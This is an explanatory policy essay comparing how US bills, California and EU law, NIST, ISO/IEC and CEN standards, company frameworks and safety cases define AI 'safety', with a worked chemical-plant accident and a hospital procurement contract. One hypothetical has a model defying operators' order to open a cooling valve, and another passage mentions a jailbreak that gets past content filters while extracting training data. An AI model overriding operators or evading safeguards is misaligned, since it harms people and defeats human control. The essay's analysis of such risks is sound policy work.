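*The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), from the newsletter Transformer, describes three major proposals before Congress: the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. All three mainly adopt the frontier sense of safety, since each would set up evaluations of frontier models and let the government block dangerous ones. The MONITOR Act would impose the strictest control before release by requiring approval for advanced models.

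The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. This provision is closer to the meaning of "safety" in trustworthy AI lists, because an unintended action can harm people without causing a catastrophe. How close depends on the final wording, especially whether bad advice that a person follows counts as a model's action.

### An accident at a chemical plant

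Suppose an engineering company builds a tool on a frontier model to advise the operators of a chemical reactor. The tool wrongly recommends closing a cooling valve. An operator follows the advice and the reactor explodes, killing 12 people and causing $300 million in damage. The model's developer is large, sells in California and Europe, and has signed the EU code. The table shows what the developer would have to report if the plant were in either place, and how that changes with the toll and the cause.

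| What happened | Developer's duty in California | Developer's duty in the EU |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty advice kills 12 and causes $300 million in damage | No report under SB 53 | Report within 10 days |
| Faulty advice kills 60 | No report under SB 53 | Report within 10 days |
| Someone deliberately uses the model to attack the plant, killing 60 | Report within 15 days, if the model helped release a chemical weapon or attacked without human oversight | Report within 10 days |

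The accident killed 12 people, too few to meet California's definition of catastrophic risk, and the model did none of the three things the definition lists. Under the state's older rules, the plant's owner would still have to report the workers' deaths to the workplace safety agency within eight hours, whether or not AI was involved. In the EU, one death is enough to require the developer to report the accident, even though an operator closed the valve, because "serious incident" includes indirect causes.

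The engineering company's position in Europe is less certain. The Act's list of critical infrastructure for high-risk systems includes water, gas, heating, electricity and road traffic, but not chemical plants. The tool would be high-risk if it were a safety component of the reactor's pressure equipment and that equipment needed an outside assessment. The company would then also have to report the deaths, once the postponed duties apply. If the tool only advised on saving energy, it probably would not count as a safety component, even though its bad advice killed people. Victims' families might have a better claim under the EU's revised product liability rules, which cover products sold from December 9, 2026 and, as Singhal notes, treat AI systems as products.

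Even if the toll rises to 60, the accident is not a catastrophe under California law. The number of deaths meets the threshold, but the model didn't help make a weapon, commit a listed crime without oversight or evade anyone's control. If the model had closed the valve itself by mistake, without oversight, that would not be murder. A person who did the same might be guilty of manslaughter, which is not on the list. The result would change if the operators had ordered the model to open the valve and it had found a way to keep the valve closed. That would probably be a loss of control, which the developer would have to report after a single death.

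In Europe, the higher toll doesn't create a new reporting duty, though it would make regulators more likely to ask whether the model poses a systemic risk. The answer would depend more on the model's reach than on the toll. If tools built on the same model gave 400 plants the same bad advice, the fault could spread at scale even if the first accident had killed nobody.

The company frameworks barely apply to either version of the accident. Sixty deaths would exceed the figure in OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, which mentions chemical "accidents" as well as attacks. But OpenAI's tiers for chemical risk measure how much a model helps people create threats, and a model that gives bad advice about cooling could score low on all of them. The explosion would probably fail the "net new" test under Meta's criteria and those in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. But the tool was unsafe in both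 versions by NIST's definition, because it endangered life while people used it as intended.

The frontier definitions apply to deliberate misuse. Suppose an attacker with little training asks the developer's public chatbot how to make the plant release toxic gas. The chatbot gives him expert-level instructions that he could not easily have found elsewhere, and he kills 60 people in the nearby town. If the gas counts as a chemical weapon, a catastrophic risk has materialized and the developer must report it in California. From January, it would have 72 hours to report a similar attack under New York's law. In Europe it must report the deaths within ten days, as before, and it would also have reason to reconsider whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The engineering company has nothing to report, since the attacker did not use its tool. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta all have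 thresholds for this kind of help, so if the model came from one of them, the attack would be strong evidence that that company's tests or safeguards had failed.

California's result still depends on the death toll, the method of attack and the degree of human oversight. If the same attack had killed 12 people, the developer would have had to report it only if the attacker had used stolen weights or the developer had lost control of the model. If the attacker had instead used the model to hack into the plant and blow up the reactor, the explosion might not count as a chemical weapon. The hack would then be a critical safety incident only if the model had carried it out without meaningful human oversight, even if 60 people died.

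## Attempts to reconcile the vocabularies, 2024 to 2026

A hospital that buys an AI product in 2026 may have to read NIST's framework, a European standard and a developer's policy on catastrophic risk, in which "safety" has different meanings. People have tried to reconcile such documents by matching their terms and by writing a single definition broad enough for everyone. Others have extended existing safety standards to AI, or named the specific harm they mean instead of relying on the word "safety".

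### Matching terms

In July 2024, NIST's Generative AI Profile adapted the agency's framework to models that produce text, images and other content. It lists 12 risks that such models create or make worse, and links each to the relevant trustworthiness characteristics. The first is easier access to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. NIST put this risk under "safe" and "explainable and interpretable".

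NIST's 2023 definition of safety, which follows the trustworthy AI sense of the word, applies only "under defined conditions". NIST later classed weapons risk, a frontier safety concern, under safety without changing the definition. A weapon obviously endangers life, but few developers would include use by terrorists in the conditions they define, so the definition would rarely cover that risk.

Ten of the 12 risks are under "safe". The table compares some of NIST's choices with its own definition.

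| Risk | Under "safe"? | Does NIST's definition fit? |
|---|---|---|
| Help with weapons | Yes | The harm fits, but attackers ignore the defined conditions |
| Confident false statements | Yes | Yes, if a doctor acts on a false summary of a patient's record |
| Environmental impacts | Yes | Partly, because much of the damage comes from training, before anyone uses the system |
| Loss of privacy | Yes | Only if it also puts somebody in danger |
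| Abusive sexual images | Yes | Often, because victims' health can suffer |
| Harmful bias | No | Yes, if the model works worse for some patients |
| Copying protected works | No | Probably not, unless "property" includes copyright |

The most important omission is bias. NIST warns in the profile that people for whom a model works badly could end up worse off than if nobody had used it, but it still treats bias separately from safety, as it did in 2023. Because NIST put nearly everything else under safety, the label barely helps a reader choose what to test.

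The profile brings some frontier practices to organizations that use NIST's guidance for ordinary risk management. NIST suggests that they plan tests for weapons-related and cyber capabilities before developing highly capable models, involve national security professionals where needed, and prepare to halt development if the risk becomes unacceptable.

NIST's list of risks does not include loss of control. NIST included only risks for which it saw existing evidence and left out "speculative risks" from more advanced future systems. The evidence has since changed on biological attacks, a risk NIST did include. NIST cited research in which models gave would-be attackers minimal help beyond a search engine. In 2025, several companies added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices, according to the *International AI Safety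 Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026).

NIST also publishes crosswalks, which are tables that match its framework with other organizations' documents. One compares NIST's seven characteristics with a clause on trustworthiness in ISO/IEC's guidance for AI applications. NIST found no counterpart for "safe" in that clause and none for "controllability" in its own list. But NIST includes much of controllability under safety, and this overlap doesn't appear in the crosswalk because the table compares headings. A reader who relied on it might conclude that NIST had ignored human control.

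### One wide definition

Bengio and colleagues cover both senses in one definition, calling an AI system safe if it is "unlikely to cause harm, whether through malicious misuse or system malfunctions". Malfunctions include both ordinary unreliability and loss of control. Bengio and colleagues define security separately, as in the 2025 edition. Using this definition of safety, the two officials in the first section could both say "safety" and then name the part they had checked, which was unreliability for the health official and misuse and loss of control for her colleague.

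Like Harding and Kirk-Giannini's conception of the field, this definition covers harm of any size. However, "unlikely to cause harm" refers only to probability. Suppose one program gives 1 user in 100 a mild headache, and another has a 1 in a million chance each year of helping someone kill a million people. The second is far less likely to cause harm, but few people would call it safer. Bengio and colleagues include severity in their definition of risk, so a careful reader can correct for the omission.

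The two named causes also don't cover every harm. A company might design a chatbot to keep people talking for as long as possible. If a lonely teenager stops sleeping because of it, the chatbot has worked as intended and nobody has used it maliciously. Bengio and colleagues do discuss risks to human autonomy, but they class them as "systemic risks", a third group that they don't mention in their definition of safety.

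"Systemic" also has more than one meaning. Bengio and colleagues use it for risks that come from how AI changes behavior, organizations and society, "rather than directly from AI capabilities". They warn that the EU AI Act uses it for risks specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. Help with a biological weapon is therefore a systemic risk under the EU's rules but a malicious-use risk in their report. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework uses "systemic" as a single label for the EU's systemic risks and California's catastrophic risks. This shortens the document, but readers have to check each law to find out which threshold applies.

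In December 2025, researchers at Cisco, a networking and security company, proposed a framework covering both AI security and AI safety. *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (Chang, Saade and colleagues, 2025) defines AI security as protecting AI systems from unauthorized use, attacks on their availability and tampering, while keeping people accountable for them. It defines AI safety as helping to ensure that systems behave "ethically, reliably, fairly, transparently, and in alignment with human values". This definition of safety covers much of NIST's list, so it is close to what NIST calls trustworthiness.

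This is a vendor's proposal and has no official standing. Chang and colleagues compare their framework with other security frameworks and give full marks on all seven points only to their own. That result is unsurprising because the company has products to sell.

Their framework is still useful for attacks that involve both safety and security. In one of their examples, an attacker gives a model instructions that get past its content filters and, at the same time, extracts private training data. A company with separate safety and security teams could record this as one incident instead of two.

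The framework works less well for accidents. For security, Chang and colleagues list 19 aims an attacker might have and 40 techniques for achieving them. For safety, they list 25 categories of harmful content. If an AI agent closes a reactor's cooling valve by mistake, there is no attacker and perhaps no harmful content, so the accident seems to belong in neither list. The word "reliably" in their definition of safety would cover it, but a team working through the lists could miss it.

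### Extending safety standards

Standards bodies have started from the engineering definition of safety and considered how AI fits it. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (TR 5469, 2024) keeps the definitions of safety and harm from IEC 61508. It covers the use of AI inside a protective function, the use of non-AI protective functions for equipment that AI controls, and the use of AI to design protective functions.

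Ordinary protection around AI is the easiest of these to analyze. Suppose an AI system takes over control of the flow into the pressure vessel at the chemical plant in the first section, but the simple device that closes the feed valve when the pressure gets too high stays in place. The pressure passed the limit once in ten years under the old controller, and passes it once a year under the AI system. The tolerable rate is still 0.00005 bursts a year, so the device may now fail on only 1 in 20,000 demands (0.00005 ÷ 1), which requires safety integrity level 4 instead of level 3.

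The engineer doesn't have to know how the AI system makes its decisions, only how often it lets the pressure rise too far and that it cannot interfere with the device. If it can change the device's settings, a single error could both raise the pressure and disable the protection, and the calculation would no longer hold. She would be wise to keep the device off any network that the AI system can reach.

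AI inside the protective device is harder to check. ISO/IEC list several obstacles, including the lack of a specification written in advance and the limits of test coverage. An engineer can write down a rule such as "close the valve at 10 bar", but not everything that makes a camera image show a person standing too close to a machine, so she trains a model on examples and then tests it.

To be 95% confident that such a device fails on no more than 1 demand in 2,000, she needs about 6,000 tests in a row without a failure, because (1 − 1/2,000)^6,000 is about 5%. The tests also have to resemble the demands the device will face in use. That is a lot of work for one camera above one machine, but it is possible. If the model keeps learning after installation, its behavior may drift away from what she tested.

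A draft European standard also broadens what counts as harm. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC wrote *AI Risk Management* (2026), or prEN 18228, to support the EU AI Act. They opened it for comment in May 2026 and plan to publish it in March 2027. It defines harm as damage to people's health or "interference with fundamental rights". Interference counts even if it causes no further damage, so reading a patient's file without permission is a harm even if she never finds out and loses nothing.

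The CEN and CENELEC draft ties safety to rights more closely than NIST's list does. If a hospital's dosing program recommends too little pain relief for one ethnic group, the draft counts the pain as a harm and probably counts the discrimination as another. But the draft also narrows Guide 51's older definition of harm, because it counts damage to property or the environment only when that damage can hurt people's health or interfere with their rights. A chemical leak that kills fish in a lake nobody uses might therefore be a harm under Guide 51 but not under the draft.

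The standard also uses the word "safety" inconsistently. It covers risks to "health, safety and fundamental rights", as if these were separate, but a note defines safety as protection from harm. Since harm includes interference with rights, safety in that note already includes the other two items.

Tolerable risk is harder to apply to rights than to burst vessels. CEN and CENELEC define some rights as absolute, meaning nobody may limit them under any circumstances, and it is hard to say how many violations a year would be tolerable. They offer guidance on rights in an annex. For all risks, they require companies to set objective criteria for what is acceptable but do not specify the levels.

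The draft does cover some deliberate harm. CEN and CENELEC say that foreseeable misuse can be intentional and that cyber threats can be hazards. The dosing program's supplier might therefore have to consider a nurse who asks for a lethal dose, as well as one who types the wrong weight.

Both documents are hard to apply to general-purpose models. Under the draft, a company starts from an intended purpose, with a specific context and conditions of use, and judges the risks against it. As Fearnley and Habli note, engineers developed safety protocols for nuclear power around largely closed systems with well-specified boundaries, while today's foundation models perform a wide range of tasks for people in many fields. The 6,000 tests make sense only if the developer knows what a typical demand looks like, and the developer of a general-purpose model does not. A new version would also need new tests.

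The standards can still work for products built on such a model, because a product like the dosing program has a purpose, a setting and known users even if the model inside it does not. They help the hospital keep its patients safe, but they are little help in deciding whether the developer should release the model.

### Naming the harm

A safety case is a document that states what "safe" means for one system in one setting. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on safety cases for frontier AI, engineers keep it up to date from the start of development until they retire the system.

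The two officials in the first section could each write one. The health official might argue that when doctors on certain wards check every discharge letter, errors in the letters will seriously injure no more than 1 patient in 100,000. Her colleague might argue that, with its current safeguards, the model has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of enabling an untrained person to make a dangerous pathogen. A reader could easily tell these claims apart and see that the second rests on weaker evidence, because the hospital can count injuries but there have been few past attacks to learn from.

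In September 2026, OpenAI said that full safety cases were still a goal, but that they are hard to make rigorous because new complexity emerges at each level of capability. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published on November 18, describes different protections for research, use by staff and public release.

The risks differ at each stage. During research, OpenAI mainly aims to contain the model in a sandbox, a sealed computing environment. When staff start to use the model, the company tests its alignment and monitors it closely. After release, it also has to protect against misuse by the public. A strong sandbox is good evidence that a model is safe during research, but not that the public won't misuse it after release. A claim that a model is safe therefore has to specify the stage as well as the harm.

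Because a safety case names specific harms, it covers only the ones its authors thought of. It also doesn't settle who chooses the acceptable level of risk, so people outside a company may know exactly what it means by "safe" and still reject the level it chose.

Governments have also dropped the general word "safety" from the names of some AI bodies. In December 2025 the International Network of AI Safety Institutes became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its British and American members had already removed "safety" from their names. The network's new name describes the members' work but doesn't specify which harms they measure, so they still have to agree on that before they can run a common test.

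### Rewriting a contract

Suppose the hospital is buying its dosing program from a supplier that built it on a general-purpose model. The draft contract contains the sentence "The supplier shall ensure the AI is safe." The supplier could sign this whether it had tested for wrong doses, break-ins or rude answers. In its profile, NIST advises organizations to put quality standards and security requirements into such contracts, and to reserve the right to evaluate a supplier's processes. The hospital could replace the sentence with the following clauses.

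| What "safe" could mean | Clause | How the hospital checks |
|---|---|---|
| The program does not harm patients in normal use | For adult inpatients, no more than 1 recommendation in 10,000 shall be dangerous before staff check it. The program shall refuse to recommend doses for children. | Run it on 30,000 past adult cases, chosen at random, and find no dangerous dose. Enter some children's records. |
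| It treats patients fairly | The share of patients for whom it recommends too little pain relief shall not differ between ethnic groups by more than 1 percentage point. | Compare large samples from each group, and repeat this every year. |
| Outsiders cannot tamper with it | Only staff on the hospital's list shall be able to change dosing tables or read patients' records. | Hire testers to try to break in. |
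| The underlying model does not help people cause a catastrophe | The supplier shall name the model and version, and provide test results on biological, chemical and cyber misuse. | Confirm that the results are for that version, and look for independent tests. |
| People stay in control of it | The program shall have no access to drug pumps or to its own logs. Staff shall be able to switch it off within one minute. | Inspect its permissions and hold a shutdown drill. |

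The first clause does not protect patients by itself. The program makes 200,000 recommendations a year, so the supplier could meet the limit and still produce 20 dangerous ones. If the regulator tolerates two dangerous doses a year, doctors and pharmacists have to catch the other 18. The contract should make catching them the hospital's job, and the hospital can check its staff by planting false recommendations in a test system. The supplier also needs some margin, because a program that gave exactly 1 dangerous recommendation in 10,000 would have only about a 5% chance of getting through 30,000 cases without one.

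The clause on catastrophe requires evidence instead of a result, because the supplier did not build the model and cannot control who else uses it. The hospital can decide whether to do business with a developer that publishes no tests, although refusing to buy the program would not make the model less dangerous, since people could still use it elsewhere.

Two more clauses would help. The first would require the supplier to give 30 days' notice before changing the underlying model, so that the hospital can repeat its tests. The second would require the supplier to report, within a fixed number of days, any newly discovered way the program or the model could hurt people, and to let the hospital stop using the program without penalty. The second clause covers harms that neither side thought of when they signed, and the hospital can check whether the supplier reported them on time.
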